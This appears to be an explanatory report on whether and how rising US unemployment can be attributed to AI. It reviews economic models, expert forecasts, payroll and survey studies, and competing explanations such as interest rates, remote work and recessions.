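Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed their expectations into the model. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed for this calculation. The median result was 4.6 percent unemployment, the same as under substantial change, and the middle half of results ran from about 4 to 6 percent. According to the model, most respondents' views about AI didn't imply anything like mass unemployment.

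### The same AI with different wages

The most important assumption for the unemployment rate is how fast pay falls when employers want fewer workers. In the main scenarios, pay for cognitive work moves halfway each year toward the level that would keep everyone employed. The next table uses the same AI assumptions as the extreme scenario and changes only how fast pay adjusts.

| How much of the pay gap closes in a year | Cognitive pay compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment | Total unemployment |
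|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If pay adjusts at once, nearly all cognitive workers keep their jobs but earn a little over half what they would have earned without AI. Total unemployment is then lower than it was before AI. If pay hardly adjusts, almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed, while those who keep their jobs do quite well. Even then, the national unemployment rate reaches only 15.2 percent.

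Economists don't agree on how quickly wages adjust. Employers typically change base pay about once a year and rarely cut it, which suggests that pay adjusts very slowly for people who stay in their jobs. Pay for new hires is much more flexible, and displaced workers who find another job often take a cut of 10 to 20 percent. Korinek and colleagues chose a middle value because employers and workers would see that the change was large and permanent. That is a sensible guess, but changing the assumed speed moves the unemployment rate by 12 percentage points here, even with the same AI.

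Wages depend on investment too. In the main version of the extreme scenario, average pay across all workers ends up 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If companies find it harder to add computers and other capital, the owners of existing capital take more of the gains, and average pay ends up 9.2 percent lower. Anyone adding wages to an indicator would therefore have to allow for the possibility that AI transforms the economy while average pay rises.

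### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's omissions probably make its unemployment figures too low. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost other people their jobs, but the model leaves out this feedback, along with recessions and financial crises. It also doesn't allow for rapid progress in robots, which could close off the construction and cleaning jobs that displaced office workers take in the model. Korinek and colleagues stop the model in 2030, largely because of robots.

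Leaving out exit from the labour force has the opposite effect. Everyone who loses a job in the model keeps searching until they find another, so the model's 11.9 percent is closer to a count of everyone AI has put out of work than to what the official rate would be.

Government policy is missing as well. A public jobs programme would lower the rate, while more generous benefits might raise it by giving people time to look for a better job.

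The model also cannot show a hiring freeze that falls mainly on the young. It divides new entrants between employment and unemployment in proportion to the size of each group, so a new graduate is no more likely to be unemployed than anyone else. If employers shrink mostly by not hiring, as the case for a separate youth series assumes, the model will miss the people affected first.

Anthropic showed a draft to outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. It has published several objections that remain unresolved. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could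 speed up technological progress.

That last objection looks serious. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds only 0.6 percent to the model's stock of ideas by 2030, because physical work still limits research and new discoveries accumulate slowly. The paper calls its estimates of this effect a probable lower bound.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells AI and has proposed policies that depend on the unemployment rate. The model's starting point also relies partly on data about how people use Claude. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the company's. More usefully, it includes its equations and inputs, so a critic can change an assumption and see how the results change. For example, someone who distrusts the company's optimism about displaced workers finding new jobs can make switching occupations harder in the model.

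### Wages that collapse while everyone has a job

Unemployment could stay low even if AI could perform every task a person can. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where they call such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master steadily more complex ones.

Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. But if there is a most complex task and machines become able to do it, wages collapse, because no employer will pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can start falling before then if automation frees workers faster than companies can build the capital to employ them productively.

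The model assumes that everyone who wants to work finds a job at the market wage, so it has no unemployment and can't predict the unemployment rate. It does show that the value of human work could collapse without the unemployment rate rising. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a related model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse unless the government redistributes income.

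In practice, wages probably couldn't fall to nothing with everyone still at work. Minimum wages would make some jobs illegal, and many people would leave the labour force if pay no longer covered travel and childcare.

### A model in which limited AI does more damage

Wang and Wong (2025) reach a much higher figure in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond issued as a working paper in 2026. They describe an AI that learns from the people who use it at work. As it learns, it makes them more productive but also gives employers more chances to replace them.

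The central equation is

growth rate of AI capability = μ × H − δ,

where H is the share of people with a job, μ is how fast AI learns from them, and δ is how fast its capability decays through errors and obsolescence. Replacing workers leaves the AI with fewer people to learn from. Its capability therefore stops growing once employment has fallen to δ ÷ μ, rather as predators stop multiplying when they run short of prey.

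Wang and Wong set δ at 0.462 and μ at 0.632, so employment settles at about 73 percent, down from 95 percent at the start. Nobody in the model leaves the labour force, so the other 27 percent are unemployed. About half of the loss, 11.5 percentage points, comes in the first five years. Those who still have jobs produce more than four and a half times as much as workers did at the start.

This is the only model here that gives unemployment above 25 percent, but its result depends heavily on the value of μ. Wang and Wong base their estimate of μ on the "learning rate" that programmers choose when they train AI. This setting controls how much a system's internal numbers change at each training step, and it doesn't measure how quickly the system becomes more capable. They use 0.001, from a range of 0.0001 to 0.01. At the bottom of that range AI never takes off, and at the top the formula gives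 about 93 percent unemployment.

The estimate of δ matters nearly as much. Wang and Wong derive 0.462 from Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady exponential rate, and mention 0.489 as an alternative based on AI error rates. Using 0.489 lowers predicted long-run unemployment from 27 to about 23 percent, so an alarm set at 25 percent would go off only with the 0.462 estimate.

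One of the checks on the model also seems to be mistaken. Wang and Wong compare its growth of about 7 percent a year with a Goldman Sachs projection of 7 percent. But their own introduction describes Goldman's figure as the total that AI would add to world GDP over a decade, whereas the model's growth doubles output per worker in ten years.

The model is more useful qualitatively, because in another of its possible outcomes AI improves without limit while employment rises modestly. Employers bargain wages down by threatening to replace workers with AI, but they keep the workers, and the AI keeps learning from them. Workers end up with a smaller share of what they produce, but unemployment is lower than in the outcome where AI stops improving.

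The values Wang and Wong chose rule out unlimited improvement in AI. If replacing a worker costs more, or employers have more bargaining power, limited and unlimited improvement both become possible, and current data can't show which one the economy is heading for. High unemployment would then be a sign of limited AI, and low unemployment would be compatible with AI that improves without limit, so treating a high rate as a warning of dangerous capability would lead to the wrong conclusion.

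### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They asked them to forecast what the economy would look like if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid.

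In the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario describes what AI can do rather than how widely people use it, and participants were reminded that regulation or practical problems could delay adoption.

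| Economists' median forecast | 2030, slow progress | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, slow progress | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment rate, ages 20–24 | 9.0% | 11.0% | 8.2% | 10.0% |
| Labour force participation rate | 61.5% | 59.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |

So economists expect AI that outperforms people at most things to raise unemployment by one percentage point. AI experts forecast higher unemployment in 2050, but their median forecast with rapid progress is still only 8 percent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, notes that even 6 percent is lower than unemployment in the years after the 2008 financial crisis.

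Labour force participation changes much more than the unemployment rate. Economists expect participation in 2050 to be 4.2 points lower with rapid progress than with slow progress, a difference of at least 10 million people. Superforecasters expect 54.6 percent participation with rapid progress, almost the same as the economists' figure. Together, the economists' median forecasts for participation and unemployment imply that about 56 percent of adults would have a job in 2050 after slow progress and about 52 percent after rapid progress. Nearly nine-tenths of that difference comes from people leaving the labour force.

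Much of the gap in unemployment between these forecasts and Anthropic's extreme scenario could come from how each counts people who stop looking for work. If three-quarters of the extra people without jobs in the extreme scenario left the labour force, as happened with industrial robots, its unemployment rate would be about 6.2 percent instead of 11.9, close to the economists' 6 percent, and participation would be nearly four percentage points lower. The robot figure comes from local areas where factories were automating, so office workers may behave differently.

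Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent to make them more representative, but that can't correct for every difference between people who complete an eight-hour survey and people who don't. The economists also gave rapid progress a probability of only 14 percent before the mathematical and cryptographic discoveries of late 2026, and might well give a higher one now.

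Giving rapid progress a higher probability wouldn't by itself change what the economists expect to follow from it, and they are very unsure about that. The median economist gives a range of 45.5 to 61 percent for labor force participation in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance that it falls below that range. Participation of 45.5 percent would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce. The median forecast of 6 percent unemployment therefore doesn't show that the economists are confident nothing terrible would happen to work.

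Karger and colleagues also calculated that learning whether AI progress would be rapid would remove only about 5 percent of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, partly because the economists thought rapid progress unlikely. The remaining variance came from uncertainty about how the economy would respond to AI and about everything else that affects growth.

Using unemployment as an indicator means inferring AI progress from the unemployment rate, which is difficult because the forecasts for different speeds of progress overlap. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2030 is 5 percent if AI progress is slow or moderate, and 6 percent if it is rapid. By their reckoning, a rate of 6 percent in 2030 could be due to machines that surpass people at most tasks or to a mild recession.

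## Telling AI job losses from recessions, policy and other causes

If unemployment reached 6 percent, it would be hard to tell whether AI was responsible, because several other shocks have hit the US economy since 2022, and some of them hurt the same office and technology jobs that AI is good at. Economists mostly try to separate the causes by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't. The main studies so far have found no mass displacement, but their authors disagree about whether AI is already keeping young people out of some office jobs.

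### Shocks that arrived at about the same time as AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when its effects on jobs would be hard to separate from those of other economic changes. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates from near zero that March, and they passed 5 percent the next year. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and fundraising harder for unprofitable start-ups. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people did much more online, and were starting to cut back.

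A tax change made software developers more expensive to employ at the same time. Until 2022, a company could deduct their salaries from its taxable income in the year it paid them. Under the new rule, it had to spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth in the first. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on American developers would owe $189,000 in federal tax, which is 21 percent of $900,000 in profit it didn't have. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

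By then, new shocks were affecting the labor market. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, attributed 293,753 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025 to the Department of Government Efficiency's campaign to shrink the federal government, according to AllMind AI's *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*. New tariffs raised costs for manufacturers that import parts. Immigration fell sharply, which tends to hold the unemployment rate down.

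| Cause | Who would lose work first | How to tell it from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Builders, start-ups, technology firms | Hiring should recover after rates fall |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | Technology and online retail staff | Cuts should stop once staffing is back to normal |
| Tax rule for software | American software developers | Little effect on other office jobs; should fade after July 2025 |
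| Federal job cuts | Government staff and contractors | Concentrated in the public sector and around Washington |
| Tariffs | Factory workers, importers, farmers | Mostly jobs that AI can't do |
| Lower immigration | Few people directly | Lowers the rate, so it could hide job losses from AI |
| Crash in AI investment | Data-centre builders, equipment makers, AI companies' staff | Follows a fall in spending on AI |

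### A crash in AI investment

AI could also cause unemployment if investors decided that AI companies would never earn enough to justify the money going into them. Construction of data centres would then stop, and the people building and equipping them would lose their jobs.

Suppose spending on AI infrastructure fell by $400 billion a year, and half of that had been spent on imported equipment. If every $200,000 of the rest had supported one American job, a million people would be out of work, raising the unemployment rate by about 0.6 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, and the full effect would probably be larger, because falling share prices would make many households spend less.

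Unemployment can rise for other reasons while a new technology spreads, as it did when the dot-com boom ended. The US rate rose from 3.9 percent at the end of 2000 to 6.3 percent in June 2003, and technology companies were among the worst hit. The downturn caused those job losses, not the internet replacing workers. Internet use kept growing throughout the slump, so rising unemployment would have been a very poor guide to how quickly the technology was spreading.

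A crash in AI investment would cause a particularly bad false alarm. Companies with less money would buy fewer chips and train fewer large models, so AI progress would probably slow just as unemployment rose. The slowdown might be short, since bankrupt data centres could sell computing cheaply to the remaining companies. But a government that responded by restricting AI would be reacting to job losses caused by too little spending on AI, and its restrictions might deepen the slump.

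### How the comparison works

Most studies of AI and jobs follow the same four steps.

1. Rate each task in an occupation by whether AI can help with it. The most widely used ratings, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, give a task 1 if a language model alone could let someone do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's average is its exposure.
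2. Rank the occupations by exposure and divide them into groups, often fifths.
3. Measure employment or unemployment in each group before and after AI arrived.
4. Subtract the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed group.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences. As a formula,

estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before).

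If unemployment rises from 3.0 to 4.5 percent among workers exposed to AI and from 5.0 to 5.5 percent among unexposed workers, the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 percentage point. This assumes that unemployment among exposed workers would also have risen by half a point without AI. The assumption fails if something else affects the two groups differently.

A rise in interest rates could easily cause greater job losses among workers exposed to AI than among others, even if AI had no effect. For example, technology firms, which employ many more of the exposed workers, might respond to higher rates by cutting a tenth of their staff, while other firms cut nobody.

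| | Exposed workers, before | Exposed workers, after | Unexposed workers, before | Unexposed workers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology firms | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Other firms | 600 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 1,000 | 990 |

Exposed employment falls by 4 percent and unexposed employment by 1 percent, so the method wrongly attributes a 3 percent loss to AI. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing people who work for the same kind of firm. Both groups shrink by 10 percent in technology firms and neither group shrinks elsewhere, so the difference is zero. With good enough data, researchers can compare exposed and unexposed colleagues at each employer in the same month.

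Controlling for the employer doesn't rule out every other cause. A technology firm that is short of money might stop developing new products, dismiss programmers and keep its cleaners. Exposed workers would then do worse than their colleagues even though AI wasn't the cause. The control can also hide part of a real effect, because a firm that replaces half its programmers with AI may need fewer cleaners, and the comparison would count only the difference between the two groups' job losses.

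More fundamentally, the method measures a gap between groups rather than total job losses. If displaced office workers compete for restaurant jobs, unemployment rises among restaurant workers too, and the estimate is too low. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, AI increases demand for builders and other manual workers, which would make the gap overstate the effect on the national unemployment rate.

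### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records, which include each person's age and job, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

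Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

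The gap came from hiring rather than an unusual rate of firing, since departures among these young people fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in unexposed ones. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Broken Rung* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also found fewer young people moving into exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI is responsible. They tested several other explanations by comparing occupations. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did 17.9 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth before adjustments. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced the gap only to 17.8 points. One reason is that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates include construction, where AI can do little.

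That test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity figures come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on industries that make goods, so they may miss what happened to technology firms in 2022. The timing is better evidence, since the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, when a gap caused by high rates should have started to close.

Excluding computer occupations also barely changes the results, and excluding technology firms shrinks them only slightly. This counts against both the tax rule and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as the main explanation. The gap also widened after Congress reversed the tax rule, which is further evidence against the tax explanation, although a year may be too short for hiring to recover fully.

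Another objection is that any hiring freeze would hurt this group most. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later and need companies to be hiring then. William Rodgers and Alice Louise Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, made this argument and blamed the business cycle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, and among people aged 18 to 21.

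Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 17.9-point gap to 9.1 points, which is only marginally significant. In a larger set of firms with a shorter history, the same adjustment cuts the gap from 19.3 to 5.9 points, and it is no longer significant. Young graduates might be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as what they missed during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education could also remove part of AI's real effect. The paper reasonably treats the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range, but the range is wide.

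The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on unexposed ones by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to unexposed occupations. Reversal of the earlier gain accounts for about 13 of those points, and the other 17 need another explanation.

The comparison within employers, which would best rule out problems at particular firms, has become less convincing. Earlier versions of the paper led with it, reporting a decline of 13 percent and later 16 percent. With improved data, the estimates still point the same way but vary much more with the choice of sample. The paper now leads with the 19 percent figure, which doesn't control for anything.

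National data give a much smaller gap than the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, the most exposed fifth did 2.2 points worse than the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The gap in the payroll records is 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, both over 20 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing far better than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the discrepancy.

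So young people probably are finding it harder to enter exposed jobs in professional services and finance, but the 19 percent figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. The best evidence that AI is involved comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group, a pattern that interest rates wouldn't obviously produce.

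*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also found that graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13 percent less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, likened this to graduating into a major recession. The comparison is fair for computer science students, but many of them also chose their major during a technology boom that had ended by the time they graduated.

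### Is remote work to blame instead?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have been mistaking the effects of remote work for those of AI. Remote work and exposure to AI are both most common in computer-based office jobs. The rank correlation between occupations' exposure to AI and their suitability for remote work is 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they're unrelated.

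Remote work gives employers a plausible reason to avoid hiring beginners. People just out of college need more supervision than experienced workers and rely more on learning from colleagues at nearby desks, and both are harder to provide remotely.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured the share of hires who were junior. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, each seemed to explain a fall in that share of about 5 percentage points by 2025 in high-exposure occupations relative to low-exposure ones. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero.

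They then compared firms and regions that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with others that had a similar mix of occupations. Those that had advertised such jobs went on to hire fewer juniors. This is useful support because it doesn't rely on guessing from a job's description how people in that job work.

When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors added the same measure of remote work to the payroll data, their gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted less junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and classify people by the seniority of their role, while Brynjolfsson and his coauthors use payrolls and classify people by age.

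Neither explanation has been established. The timing slightly favours AI as the cause, since remote work has been fairly stable since 2023 while the payroll gap has kept growing. But Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't show whether remote work explains the most recent widening. If Lambert and Schindler are right, much of the weakness in junior hiring is not evidence of what AI can do, and companies could fix it by learning to manage new staff better.

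### Comparing Danish firms that use AI with those that don't

All these studies infer AI use from people's occupations. Denmark has better data, because its statistical office can survey workers about AI and match their answers to tax records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses answers given in late 2024 by 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and customer support staff.

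Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 2 percent after two years. This held even for people who used a chatbot daily.

They also found the same decline among young Danes in exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in America. But young people did no worse at workplaces that encouraged the use of AI than at those that didn't. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the effect to appear first where employers had adopted AI, so this is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

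The comparison could still miss an effect in several ways. About 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used one at work, so the "non-adopters" were also using AI to some extent. A firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected to use AI next year would look like one that cut jobs without AI. Firms with AI might also take customers from rivals that hadn't adopted it, and the job losses would then occur at those rivals.

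Firms also choose whether to adopt AI. Lee (2026) notes in *Position* that they use it where they expect the largest benefit, and that a shortage of workers can be a reason to invest. A growing company that can't find enough staff might buy AI and keep hiring, which would make AI look harmless to jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard partly deal with this by comparing how each workplace changed over time, but growth that began at the same time as adoption would still bias their results.

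The study's main weakness by now is its age. Its data end in December 2024, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chatbot. A finding about chatbots can't rule out job losses from AI agents that finish a day's programming work. The study's most lasting result may be that tasks changed within jobs. Workers took on new tasks such as checking AI's output, and 85 percent of users spent the time they saved on other work. Employers could reorganise a great deal of work in this way before it affected unemployment.

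### Looking for an effect across the whole labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, asks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. Its index can be written as

change in occupational mix = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of workers now − share at the start|.

The index measures how much the mix of jobs has changed, so if 3 of 100 workers switch from being clerks to being carers, it is 3 percent. The reasoning behind the test, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, is that large-scale automation by AI should reduce the share of people working in the jobs most at risk. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reported that in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed about as it had in the early years of personal computers and the internet. The Lab's update of October 14, 2026, still found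 no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, and the Lab repeats the test regularly. But the index can miss large job losses. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and the index would be zero. The index also doesn't account for age. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations, so a 19 percent shortfall in that group would move the index by about one point at most. If employers hired older people into those jobs instead, it wouldn't move at all. So the Yale and ADP findings are compatible.

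Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic studied unemployment directly. To measure each job's exposure to AI, they started with the Eloundou ratings but counted a task only if people were using Claude for it at work. Tasks that people handed over completely got full weight, and tasks where Claude assisted got half. They then averaged the tasks in each job, weighted by the time people spend on them. Programmers had the highest exposure, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none.

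Language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude was covering only 33 percent. This gap explains how AI can be capable of many tasks without causing much unemployment. It also means the exposure scores will go out of date as people use AI for more tasks.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the monthly household survey to compare unemployment rates for the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and the 30 percent with no exposure. The gap between the two rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The smallest rise their method can reliably detect is about one percentage point, which would mean roughly 430,000 more unemployed people and add 0.25 points to the national rate.

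They say they would notice a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," which would double unemployment in the exposed group from 3 to 6 percent. They would also notice if everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs were out of work, which would raise the group's rate to 43 percent and the national rate to 13 percent.

The exposed workers also earn 47 percent more than the other group and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, so a problem that affects only graduates could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The study relies on how people use one company's product, and that company is studying the effects of its own industry. However, Yale, which doesn't sell AI, also found no effect on unemployment.

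AI might be affecting pay rather than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in those highly exposed to AI, but no effect on employment. The ADP records show little difference in base pay. Apollo's effect is also largest for service workers and the lowest paid, whose wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022. The end of those shortages seems to explain the decline at least as well as AI does.

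### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million of these jobs, compared with 33.4 million had that growth continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs.

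Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the gap of 1.5 million depends on the trend used to estimate the expected number of jobs. The gap is about 4.5 percent of that number, which means growth has been slower by roughly two-thirds of a percentage point a year over the seven years since 2019. Anything that slowed white-collar job growth by that much would produce the same gap, including slower population growth or companies moving office work abroad. The size of the gap also depends on which years set the trend, since a trend that begins in 2005 includes a financial crisis and the long recovery from it.

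The timing of the decline doesn't fit AI particularly well. White-collar employment began to fall five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies were using it much and the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates by nearly five percentage points. The researchers say that higher rates and the end of pandemic hiring may be partly responsible. AI may explain why these jobs hadn't come back by 2026, but comparing employment with an earlier trend can't show that.

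Some of the organisations involved also have a stake in the answer. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US began with more than $500 million for education and training, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Their stake is a reason to repeat the estimate with a proper comparison group, though not to reject it.

Even if the estimate is right, 1.5 million missing jobs do not mean that 1.5 million more people are unemployed. If the people who would have held those jobs were all looking for work, they would account for 0.9 points of the unemployment rate, or more than a fifth of all unemployment in November. Many of them probably have other jobs or are not looking for work, which is one reason the headline rate is so steady.

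### What employers say about their own layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the reasons employers give publicly for job cuts, but a few large companies can change the totals with one announcement each. In the first nine months of 2025, employers explicitly linked 17,375 cuts to AI. The firm counted another 20,219 under "technological updates", which may include some AI. Employers attributed 208,227 to economic conditions. In October alone, they linked about 31,000 cuts to AI, more than in the previous nine months together, although AI's abilities had not made a similar jump that month.

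Employers have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 can admit the mistake when cutting jobs, or can tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Critics call the second option "AI washing", and Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* summarizes the suspicion that companies cite AI to justify layoffs they wanted anyway.

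Other employers have reasons not to attribute job cuts to AI. Doing so can anger customers and politicians, and it may frighten the remaining staff, whose help the company needs to make the AI work. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in the months after October 2025 began. It was investing heavily in AI at the time, but said the cuts were meant to reduce bureaucracy. Both could have played a part. Managers themselves may not know how many of the people they dismissed would have kept their jobs without AI.

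Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who give notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. In the first months, no employer ticked it. It is hard to believe that automation played no part in any of these layoffs, which suggests that a government can't learn much by asking employers a question that is embarrassing to answer and difficult to check.

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a more ambitious scheme in November 2025, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it.

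The bill's most valuable part is its question about unfilled positions, because the payroll evidence suggests that any effect of AI is showing up there, where layoff counts miss it. But the bill would still rely on each company's opinion about causes. It would be more useful if it required facts that companies can't easily distort, such as the number of people they employ in each occupation, how many they hired and how much they spent on AI. Researchers could then compare heavy users of AI with similar companies and work out the causes themselves.

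### What would justify blaming AI for a large rise

A very large rise in unemployment would be easier to explain than the small changes economists now debate. If unemployment went from 4 to 10 percent, about 10 million more people would be out of work. If AI caused this solely by displacing the most exposed quarter of workers, their unemployment rate would have to rise by 24 percentage points. Massenkoff and McCrory's method can detect a rise of one point, so it would easily detect one that large. If unemployment instead rose by about 6 points in every group, something other than AI would almost certainly be the main cause.

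Output also helps distinguish AI job losses from those caused by a recession. Companies lay people off in a recession because they are selling less, whereas companies that replace workers with AI can sell as much as before. If insurers were settling a record number of claims with half the staff, weak demand couldn't explain the missing jobs. One quarter of such data wouldn't be enough to attribute the losses to AI, because output per worker sometimes jumps early in a recovery, when companies are slow to rehire.

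The case for blaming AI would be much stronger if employers cut exposed jobs soon after they started using AI heavily, and similar employers without heavy AI use cut fewer. Ideally, the same pattern would appear in countries with different interest rates and tax rules. So far, exposed occupations do look worse for young people, and worst where people hand whole tasks to AI. But the Danish adopters look no different from anyone else, and the national unemployment rate has hardly moved. This is reason to suspect that AI is slowing some hiring, but the evidence is far too weak to blame it for a large rise in unemployment.

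Job losses from AI are hardest to identify in a recession, which is also when unemployment is most likely to reach an alarm's threshold. Recessions usually hit builders and factory workers harder than office workers, so the unexposed group is no longer a good guide to what would have happened to the exposed group without AI. Suppose a recession alone would raise unemployment from 6 to 11 percent among unexposed workers and from 3 to 5 percent among exposed ones, and AI adds another 2 points to the exposed group's rate. The estimated effect of AI is then (7 − 3) − (11 − 6) = −1, which wrongly suggests that AI lowered unemployment among exposed workers by 1 point when it actually raised it by 2.

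Researchers could try to correct for this by looking at earlier recessions, but recessions differ in which workers they hurt. In 2020 the pandemic closed restaurants but spared people who could work from home. In 2001 technology workers did badly, and a slump that began with a crash in AI investment would probably hurt them again.

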